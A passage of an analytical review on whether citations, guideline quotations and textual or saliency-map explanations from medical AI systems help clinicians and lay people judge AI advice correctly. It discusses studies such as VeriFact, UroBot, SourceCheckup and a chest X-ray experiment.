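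A program first checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section. Another LLM then read the question, the claim and the quotation, and decided whether the quotation supported every point in the claim. It saw nothing else from the guideline, like a clinician who reads only what is on the screen. Finally, the researchers searched the sections that each model had received for better quotations. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

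| Model | Genuine quotation beside the claim | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the models rarely invented a quotation, and their usual failure was to quote too little. In the prostate cancer case, an LLM might correctly write "High-risk disease calls for radiotherapy with two to three years of hormone therapy" and quote "Offer radiotherapy with hormone therapy in high-risk disease." The quotation is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't confirm the duration, so it would have looked just as good if the LLM had written "six months".

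For Claude Opus 5, 97.7% of claims had a quotation that supported at least part of them, so nearly all of the shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim. The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had received. This is easier to fix than a guideline that doesn't cover the question, because the software could search again whenever a quotation doesn't support the whole claim.

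The test treated each sentence as one claim, although a long sentence can contain several points. If the sentence were split into atomic facts, each with its own evidence, the duration would have its own row with nothing beside it to confirm it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that claim length did not fully explain why quotations did not fully support the claims.

These results matter for the Munich trial because a clinician in a hurry may take the presence of a source as proof. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers often did so. Quotations that leave out the dose or duration might therefore raise trust almost as much as complete ones.

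A passage can also fully support a claim but be out of date. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a question-answering system for cancer care that tries to catch this. One check compares every claim with the retrieved passages and ignores the answer's own citations, so a plausible but invented citation can't help a claim pass. Another opens the cited page to confirm that the claim is there. A third looks for newer versions of the guideline, and it can flag a claim as outdated only if it quotes the newer passage, because the LLM might otherwise rely on its own faulty memory of how the guidelines have changed.

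### Checking claims against the patient's record

A treatment recommendation also depends on facts about the patient, which the Munich software takes from the question without checking. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford that checks such facts against the patient's medical record. The system splits both a text about the patient and all the notes in the record into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves the most relevant ones from the notes, and an LLM labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

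One example is an LLM's summary of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay for a bile duct infection. According to the summary, doctors intubated him "due to worsening septic shock". The nursing notes show that they intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported". It labelled the claim that he had arrived with vomiting "not addressed", because the retrieved notes contained no mention of it. It found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims, all but these two and one about his heart disease.

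The Munich software can label a claim only "true" or "false", so the LLM has to choose one even when a guideline doesn't cover the claim. The "not addressed" label is useful because a clinician would want to know that there is no evidence either way.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and others by an LLM. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the researchers settled disagreements. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, checking the 30 statements about the man with the bile duct infection would take over an hour, so clinicians are unlikely to do it routinely without help.

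The test also supports the use of atomic facts. In the doctors' summaries, 19.8% of sentences could not be labeled true or false, often because they were incomplete or vague. When an LLM rewrote the same summaries as atomic facts, the figure was 0.4%. Clinicians also agreed with each other more often about atomic facts than about sentences (88.5% vs. 84.7% for the LLM's summaries, and 73.3% vs. 66.6% for the doctors').

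VeriFact agreed with the final labels up to 92.7% of the time. Chung and colleagues compare this with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians and suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician. The two numbers measure different things, however. When two clinicians disagree, at least one is wrong, so their agreement with each other reflects both people's mistakes. Suppose that each clinician matches the correct label with probability a, that their mistakes are independent, and that two mistaken clinicians choose the same wrong label. They agree with probability

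a² + (1 − a)²

which equals 88.5% when a is about 94%. By this estimate, an average clinician would match the correct labels slightly more often than VeriFact did. If clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower and VeriFact might come out ahead. It seems fair to say that VeriFact performs at about the level of a clinician.

Clinicians found it much harder to agree on which statements were unsupported. Among atomic facts from the LLM's summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34%. This is close to the 33% produced by a two-against-one split, in which one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees. High overall agreement therefore came mostly from the many obviously supported statements, while clinicians often disagreed about the statements a checker is meant to catch.

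The evaluation of the Munich software has a similar weakness. Four physicians judged the set of 60 prostate and breast cancer questions, and all four agreed in 85% of cases. But their agreement beyond chance was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Vladika and colleagues attribute the low score to the rarity of errors, which makes high agreement likely by chance alone. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the 85% is weak evidence that the physicians agreed on which facts were wrong. For the tumour board cases, one medically trained scientist made the judgements under supervision.

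Some disagreement may be unavoidable. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that medical claims often leave out details needed to judge them, and that labels such as "true" are partly subjective. It favours treating fact-checking as a conversation with the user over having software deliver a verdict. For example, the useful response to "Hormone therapy should last six months" is to ask which patients it refers to. An interface that shows the evidence without a verdict would leave this judgement to the clinician, who knows the patient.

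### What a trust rating leaves unmeasured

The Munich trust figures combine right and wrong recommendations. A system might make 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. With one display, clinicians might trust 66 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. With another, they might trust 53 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones. Trust would be 66% in both cases, almost exactly the level in the trial, but the first display would have helped clinicians spot all the wrong ones, while the second would just have made them more trusting. Because most advice from a good system is right, average trust should rise even if a display exposes every error.

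Ratings also don't show whether clinicians examined the evidence, since a clinician who skips it can still rate the system highly. To find out, researchers would need to record which passages clinicians opened or ask questions about what they read. If a display gives a 350-word passage for each of seven claims, reading them all takes about ten minutes at an ordinary pace. Highlighting the relevant sentence in each passage would cut this to perhaps a minute.

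*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) reports an experiment on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which physicians saw 12 invented cases with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from an AI model. Physicians rated the model as more reliable after viewing information about its quality, yet they were largely unable to describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. The information seems to have increased their confidence even though they took in little of it. Clinicians may use links to guidelines more carefully, because these are more specific than a general description of a model, but a higher trust rating can't establish that.

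Studies report higher trust more often than better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use AI increased in 28 of 57 studies. Only 11 found a change in behaviour that the review classed as positive. These changes include accepting the AI's advice more often and overriding it less, which are improvements only when the advice is right.

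A lower rating doesn't guarantee that a clinician will reject the advice, either. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, about half of them deliberately wrong. They rated their trust in the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so participants may have been willing to accept more of the wrong advice.

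## The UroBot study, where answers came with citations and source passages

UroBot, a chatbot for urologists, also cites guidelines in its answers and shows the passages it cites, but it doesn't check each claim separately as the Munich software does. In a randomized study, urologists preferred UroBot to ChatGPT on trust. Its answers were also more often correct, so it is hard to know how much the citations contributed to that preference.

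### How UroBot works

*Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model* (Hetz, Carl and colleagues, 2024) describes UroBot, which uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with all 20 guidelines of the European Association of Urology, more than 2,000 pages. Each guideline passage is about 1,000 characters and is tagged with its page number. The LLM gets ten passages per question and answers in under five seconds. UroBot shows the passages and the name of their source document with the answer.

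The references come from these tags and not from the LLM's memory, so invented references are unlikely. But Hetz and colleagues point out that the LLM may still use information from outside the passages. The urologist would then see genuine guideline text that had little to do with the answer.

The researchers tested UroBot on 200 multiple-choice questions from the European Board of Urology, running the whole set ten times. Access to the guidelines improved all three of the LLMs they tried:

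| LLM | Correct answers without the guidelines | Correct answers as UroBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 88.4% |

Urologists average 68.7% on these questions, but they answer without access to the guidelines. The gain from retrieval shrinks from 23 points to about 11 as the LLM improves, and it may be even smaller with current models. With GPT-4o, the gain is still large enough that a urologist could notice better answers without looking at the citations.

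### The comparison with ChatGPT

*Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) compared UroBot with ChatGPT. Thirty urologists assessed both chatbots in ten rounds, each about a case of urological cancer, and rated their preference after every round. This version of UroBot used GPT-4o, according to the review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*.

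| Assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the urologists consistently preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. A preference shows which chatbot they trusted more but not by how much, so this result is hard to compare with the effect size in the Munich trial (d = 0.94).

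About 28% of ChatGPT's citations pointed to sources that were outdated or did not exist, and 83% named no specific section. The European guidelines average over 100 pages each, so a reference to a whole guideline is of little use to a clinician with a patient waiting. UroBot's references all matched the guidelines down to the subsection and page.

The percentages in the table are the urologists' assessments. A urologist who sees a guideline passage beside a recommendation may be more willing to call it correct, so the citations could have influenced even the first row. But they didn't always persuade the urologists. If the percentages are shares of the same set of assessments, 27% of UroBot's recommendations were not judged correct and only 16% lacked verifiable sources, so at least 11% had verifiable sources but were still not judged correct.

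### Separating good citations from good answers

Better answers alone could raise trust. Suppose urologists trust 70% of correct recommendations and 30% of incorrect ones, and ignore citations. They would trust 50% of ChatGPT's recommendations, since half are correct, and 59% of UroBot's, since 73% are correct (0.73 × 70% + 0.27 × 30%).

The study also compared precise citations with poor ones. If urologists noticed that some of ChatGPT's sources didn't exist, they may have trusted it less than if it had cited nothing. Their preference for UroBot could therefore come partly from this loss of trust and partly from UroBot's better citations.

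To separate these effects, researchers could write the answers in advance and vary only what appears beside them. They would prepare a right and a wrong answer to each of 16 cases, and show each answer in one of four ways:

| Display | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Answer alone | How much urologists trust the answer for its content |
| Answer and guideline reference | Whether a citation changes trust |
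| Answer, reference and the relevant passage | Whether seeing the evidence adds anything |
| Answer, reference and an irrelevant passage | Whether any official-looking text has the same effect |

This gives eight combinations of answer and display. Each urologist would see every combination twice, and the researchers would rotate the combinations so that each case appeared equally often in each one. The urologists would write down their own plan before seeing the answer, then rate their trust and give a final plan. If the relevant passage raised trust in right answers and lowered it in wrong ones, it would be helping the urologists judge the answers. If the irrelevant passage raised trust just as much, they would be responding to the presence of a passage rather than its content.

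Thirty urologists would be too few. Each combination would get 60 judgements, so the difference between two displays in how often urologists followed a wrong answer would have a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. With 200 urologists, the margin would be about 7 points, or somewhat more after accounting for the similarity among each person's judgements.

### What citations do to lay readers

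Two experiments have used parts of this design, both with members of the public rather than clinicians. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers before a separate web search found pages on the same subject to cite, so the citations couldn't improve the answers. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some were given random links taken from other people's questions.

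Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Relative to the variation in ratings, the increases over no citations were about d = 0.16 and 0.19, smaller than the effect of even the weakest traditional transparency feature in the Munich trial. Trust did not differ significantly between one citation and five.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, while random ones raised it by 0.13, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes even the main result less certain than it looks.

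Participants could hover over a citation to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%), and they tended to trust those 193 less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have started to doubt it after seeing an irrelevant address.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people followed an LLM's answers. In the study, 308 American adults each received eight factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. An invented LLM called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three web links, or with both.

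| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more when it was wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

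Sources alone still wouldn't always lead to the best decisions. Showing both led participants to accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers than showing sources alone, but also 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. At those rates, showing both produces more correct decisions whenever the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. They would also accept more of the AI's mistakes, which matters if a wrong treatment does much more harm than missing a good one.

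Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no sources. This difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Even those who opened a source answered incorrectly 63% of the time in these cases, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

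Sources also made participants more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, their average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Some wrote that having sources made an answer more credible.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which was another clue that the answer was wrong. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. A reader can notice a contradiction like this without checking a source. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers found the contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than assigning them at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in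 other ways.

Clinicians may not be better than these participants at spotting a poor source, even though they know more about the subject. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed LLM answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. The study recommends against relying on physicians to catch citation problems.

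### How often medical citations are sound

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had good sources, which users of medical chatbots often lack. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

Whether a cited source exists depends heavily on whether the LLM can search. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned search off and asked three models for recent papers on ten topics in neurocritical care. Two experts then looked up all 300 references.

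| Model (March 2026) | References with any error | References that did not exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

Invented references were more likely than real ones to lack an identifier, such as a DOI, which links to a paper. But three of the 85 invented references had an identifier that led to a real publication, so a working link does not prove that a reference is real.

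Invented sources become rare when a model can search. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed invented references among 4,979 from OpenEvidence, a RAG tool for clinicians. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* did not test this either. It found that 49.34% of citations on orthopaedic guidelines had fully correct bibliographic details, and it describes this figure as an upper bound on their reliability because a correctly cited source can still be irrelevant.

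In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the sources an LLM cites support its statements. Their software, SourceCheckup, writes typical medical questions, collects an LLM's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and checks every statement against the sources. The researchers ran 800 questions through seven LLMs, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors independently assess the results.

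Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something that their sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. If the unsupported statements were scattered at random, only 17% of answers with five statements (0.7⁵) would be fully supported. Just over half of all its answers actually were, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A clinician who checks one answer and finds it well supported therefore learns little about the next.

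Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier version of the test, which covered five models. Four of them often gave web addresses that didn't work, but the fifth, which searched the web first, did not. Search thus seems to have largely solved the problem of missing sources, but not that of unsupported claims. In Zhang and colleagues' test of newer models, genuine quotations still often supported only part of a claim.

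*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) reports a quotable figure of 60 to 65%, but it measures something different. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5) read reports of 97 clinical trials and answered a standard set of questions to judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in the trial had distorted its result. The models also explained their answers. A program then searched the report by keyword for the five passages that best matched each answer, and GPT-5 decided whether those passages supported it.

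The passages supported 60 to 65% of the answers, with GPT-5 highest at 64.3%. Yet when Liang and colleagues reduced the models' judgements to two categories, 90 to 98% matched those of human reviewers, so a judgement can evidently be right without a supporting passage.

The models in this study did not choose the passages, so the result does not measure how often they cite accurately. It may also be too low, because a model can correctly answer that a report gives no information on some point, and no passage can confirm that directly. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, yet the two scored within about five points of each other, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from the search or the questions. GPT-5 also judged its own answers, which could have raised or lowered its score.

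Checking references can still reveal a good deal about an answer. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 78.3% of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references for 44 right answers and 44 wrong ones, and found invented or misrepresented references in 15.9% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Before checking, a reader should therefore put the chance of a wrong answer at about 22%. After finding a faulty reference, it becomes

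(0.217 × 0.5) / (0.217 × 0.5 + 0.783 × 0.159) ≈ 47%

and after finding sound references it falls to about 14%. The check is informative, but one in seven answers with sound references would still be wrong.

One reason is that an LLM can summarize several studies accurately and still combine them into the wrong recommendation for a particular patient, as a physician's commentary, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), points out. A clinician can find the cited passage quickly, but judging whether the study applies to the patient and whether the conclusion follows takes much more work.

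### Whether clinicians open the sources

This matters only if clinicians look at the sources, and there seem to be no published figures on how often they do so in OpenEvidence or similar tools. Such figures would be valuable because these tools are widely used. OpenEvidence's developer reports that over 40% of American physicians consult it daily, according to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. In Lotan and colleagues' test, the tool gave an average of 33 references per question, far more than a clinician is likely to open between patients.

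Some doctors say they check AI answers. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, one physician used Perplexity, an AI search engine, because it lists its sources. But physicians also said they judged answers by their own knowledge or gut feeling, and interviews can't show how often they did either.

The nearest click data come from a library that runs literature searches for its patrons. According to *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches*, patrons opened 10% of the links to scholarly papers at least once (1,078 of 10,381). They opened 38% of the links to UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians consult while treating patients, but there were only 88 of those links. People who ask for a list of papers expect to choose among them, whereas a chatbot's user already has an answer and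 may see no reason to open the sources.

UroBot shows the source passage on the screen, so a urologist can check an answer without clicking. The urologist can also skip the passage, so clicks would be a poor measure of checking.

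## The chest X-ray study, where textual explanations increased agreement with wrong advice

A clinician can check an AI's treatment recommendation against a guideline, but the evidence for a chest X-ray finding is the image itself, and a textual explanation describes what the model supposedly found there. *Fool Me Once?*, published in November 2024, reports an early controlled test of such explanations on clinicians. The researchers compared textual explanations with saliency maps, a combination of the two, and no explanation. Participants liked the text best, but they were also more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with text.

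### How the study worked

The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan before they collected data. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not yet specialists. About 39% were training as radiologists, and most participants came from Romania or the United Kingdom. All had passed a screening test on three X-rays. They worked online for about an hour, and the top-scoring fifth earned double pay.

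Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of the four displays. For every X-ray the software named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Either of the last two counted as agreeing with the AI. The advice was right for 56 of the X-rays (70%) and wrong for 24, and the researchers kept this proportion the same for each display. They randomized the order of the displays and varied which display each image was paired with, so that every image appeared equally often with all four.

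Participants believed they were using four AI models, each with its own name and colour, but all the advice came from the same image classifier. Differences in how they rated the four "models" therefore reflect the displays, not the quality of the advice.

The classifier first chose a finding, and a text generator then wrote a sentence to go with it. The generator had learned from explanations in real radiology reports, an approach that Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) introduced. The system scored 0.75 at distinguishing X-rays with a finding from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The system predates current ones, such as the one in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), which writes out its reasoning at length.

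### Four combinations of advice and explanation

An explanation can be poor when the advice is right, or contain much that is true when the advice is wrong. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had already treated the correctness of explanations and of advice separately in a bird-identification experiment. In the X-ray study, three experienced radiologists judged whether each finding was present, and their majority view determined whether the advice was right. They also rated the correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7.

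They rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding when the advice was right, and how correctly it pointed to image features that would be relevant to the finding when the advice was wrong. For example, a sentence can accurately describe a shadow that might mean bleeding even though the patient isn't bleeding.

The researchers then split the explanations of each type into a more correct and a less correct half, which gives four situations. These are their examples:

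| Situation | Advice | Explanation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | The AI suggests atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung). The text attributes streaky shadows at the base of the lungs to it. |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct | The AI suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). The text says patchy shadows may be atelectasis, then adds aspiration and pneumonia as alternatives. |
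| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | The AI suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). The text describes shadows near the centre of both lungs and lists bleeding among four possible causes. |
| Convincing | Right | More correct | The AI suggests pneumonia. The text describes a shadow in the right lower lung and calls it probably atelectasis but possibly pneumonia. |

These explanations could still contain errors, because "more correct" is a relative term. In the convincing example, the text even rates another diagnosis as more likely than the one the AI suggested. Radiologists often hedge this way in their reports, and the model had learned to do the same.

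### What the explanations did to decisions

*Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025), the doctoral thesis of the study's lead author, gives the percentage of correct answers with each display. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and in image difficulty.

| Advice | No explanation | Saliency map | Text | Both |
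| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Right | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Wrong | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |

Across all the advice, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and saliency maps together. It was also lower than with saliency maps alone, by 6.2 points according to the researchers, although the figures in the table differ by 6.7. Both differences were statistically significant. The 6.3-point gap between text and no explanation fell just short of significance.

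These results are not very precise. Each participant saw six pieces of wrong advice with each display, which gives about 510 judgements per display and a margin of error of roughly 6 points for the difference between two displays. There is reasonable evidence that text did worse than the other displays, but the true difference could be quite small.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text explanations and 63.8% of the time, on average, with the other displays. Compared with no explanation, text raised agreement with wrong advice by 6.3 percentage points and with right advice by only 0.7. At those rates, adding text would improve decisions only if the AI were right more than 90% of the time. That threshold may be too low, because the 0.7-point increase could easily be due to chance.

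The researchers suggest that participants relied more on text because it sounds assertive or human. Another possibility is that the text's hedging made "maybe present" seem a safe answer, since a reader told that a shadow "could be" one of four things has little reason to rule any of them out. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not vary the wording.

The results for the four situations show when explanations helped and when they did harm:

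| Situation | No explanation | Saliency map | Text | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing (advice wrong, explanation less correct) | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Misleading (advice wrong, explanation more correct) | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Confusing (advice right, explanation less correct) | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Convincing (advice right, explanation more correct) | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |

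Text did the most harm in the misleading cases. Participants agreed with the wrong advice 59.1% of the time, compared with 49.0% when they had no explanation, so their accuracy was 10.1 points lower. This is the study's most striking result but one of its less secure ones, because it comes from only some of the 24 images with wrong advice and was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of images, because the cases without an explanation had no rating of their own and the researchers had to sort them by the average rating of the three explanations for the same image.

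The table also suggests that participants barely noticed how correct the text was when the advice was right. They were 7.4 points more accurate with the more correct texts than with the less correct ones (78.7% against 71.3%), but people who saw no explanation also did 7.1 points better on the corresponding images, so those images were probably easier. The difference was 13.5 points with saliency maps and 16.9 with maps and text together, so poor maps, unlike poor texts, made people doubt right advice.

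This insensitivity occasionally helped. In the confusing cases, participants given textual explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than those given saliency maps, because they accepted the right advice despite its poor explanation. But they were no better at judging the advice, and the same readiness to agree made them less accurate when it was wrong.

### When text and saliency maps worked together

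The researchers call an explanation "insightful" when its correctness matches that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases. With insightful explanations, participants did best when they saw text and saliency maps together. They were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% for saliency maps alone, 70.2% for no explanation and 69.4% for text alone. The advantage over no explanation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is one of the firmer results in the study.

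When the explanation did not match the advice, the combination appeared to do harm. Accuracy was 60.0% with both forms and 63.9% with no explanation, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Over all the cases, the gains and losses cancelled out, with accuracy at 66.3% for the combination and 67.0% for no explanation. *Fool Me Once?* describes the combination as the most useful type of explanation, but this holds only for the insightful cases, which a clinician can't select in advance without knowing whether the advice is right.

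If a developer has decided to include text, combining it with a saliency map is still better than using text alone, because the combination reduced agreement with wrong advice without significantly increasing the time spent on each case. Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a case with no explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Text alone added about 7 seconds, or 19%, compared with no explanation. Participants did not spend longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, so the added time doesn't seem to reflect closer scrutiny when something was wrong.

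### Preferred explanations and useful explanations

After the last X-ray, participants ranked the four "models" from best to worst. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text combined with saliency maps (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and saliency maps alone (3.11). Slightly more participants ranked the combination first (40.0%, against 38.9% for text alone), but many others disliked it. Text alone also scored highest on all five characteristics in the questionnaire, which included trust and how easy the explanations were to understand.

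Participants thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate, on average, than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. If the researchers had measured only trust and preference, they would have concluded that text was the best display and that saliency maps were worse than no explanation. But when the advice was wrong, participants made significantly fewer mistakes with saliency maps than with text.

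Participants' comments help explain the preference. One called the text "intuitive" and said it allowed a rapid decision about whether to agree. Another complained that the maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs. That is a fair criticism, but a reader can also take a highlight in an impossible place as a sign that something has gone wrong. Participants seem to have recognized this at least some of the time. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated the less correct maps as more useful. This pattern did not appear for text, or for the two forms together.

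Some participants also found it confusing when the map and the text disagreed, for instance when one indicated the left lung and the other the right. These conflicts may partly explain why participants who saw both accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw only text.

Participants also rated how useful each explanation was in deciding whether the AI was right. They again rated text highest, with an average of 4.11 out of 7 when they agreed with the AI and 3.17 when they disagreed. A high rating may therefore partly reflect that the explanation supported the participant's own answer. The ratings were still related to actual usefulness, since participants rated text somewhat higher on cases they got right (3.93) than on cases they got wrong (3.57). This link was about equally strong for every type of explanation, so no one could have used it to tell that text was the riskiest.

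In a later survey, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians also preferred a combination of image and text, specifically a box around the finding and a written report. Across the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### How far the results apply

The researchers excluded practising radiologists because they wanted people who could read an X-ray but would still pay attention to the AI. Specialists might respond less to any explanation. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, image annotations made non-radiologists somewhat more accurate, but radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The results of *Fool Me Once?* are therefore most relevant to a junior doctor or an emergency physician reading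 an image without a radiologist nearby.

The software named one finding per image and always claimed that it was present, which kept the display simple and prevented texts about different findings from contradicting each other. Every mistake was therefore a false alarm. Accepting one could lead to unnecessary tests or treatment, but accepting an AI's false assurance that nothing is wrong is more dangerous, and the study did not test whether text makes that more likely. Much of the agreement was also tentative. With every display, only about a third of the answers that a finding was present were "definitely", and the rest were "maybe".

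The study's AI was wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than most hospitals would accept. The researchers tried 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy in pilot studies and chose 70% as a compromise between realism and the number of participants they could afford. Participants would still have scored higher by agreeing with all of the AI's advice, which would have made them right 70% of the time. They caught about half of the false alarms but rejected more than a quarter of the correct advice. With this AI and these participants, under-reliance was as much of a problem as over-reliance, and none of the explanations solved it.

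Participants also saw the AI's advice before forming their own opinion. The researchers chose this order to make people engage with the explanations, and Kayser cites earlier work in which it increased reliance on the AI. Because of this order, the study can't separate relying on the AI from simply agreeing with it. The comparison between the four displays is still fair because they all used the same order.

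The right answers are also uncertain. The three radiologists' agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.45 to 0.50 out of 1, even after the researchers had removed the most disputed images. A single X-ray often can't settle whether a patient has pneumonia, so some of the advice counted as wrong may have been right. Such errors would be more likely to shrink the differences between displays than to create them.

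The model's age is harder to account for. A newer model would probably give wrong advice less often and describe images more accurately, but more accurate descriptions can also make its remaining mistakes more persuasive, as in the misleading cases. Persuasive support for wrong advice is still a problem with newer models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians adopted both right and wrong answers from an LLM more readily when a citation supported them.

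## Skin and radiology experiments with explanations written by language models

Experiments after the chest X-ray study used general-purpose LLMs, whose explanations are longer and more fluent. Text from these models made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice. Results for physicians are more mixed and depend partly on the explanation's format.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin image. All participants saw the diagnosis and how confident the AI was in it. One group saw nothing else, while each of the other three also saw either a saliency map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

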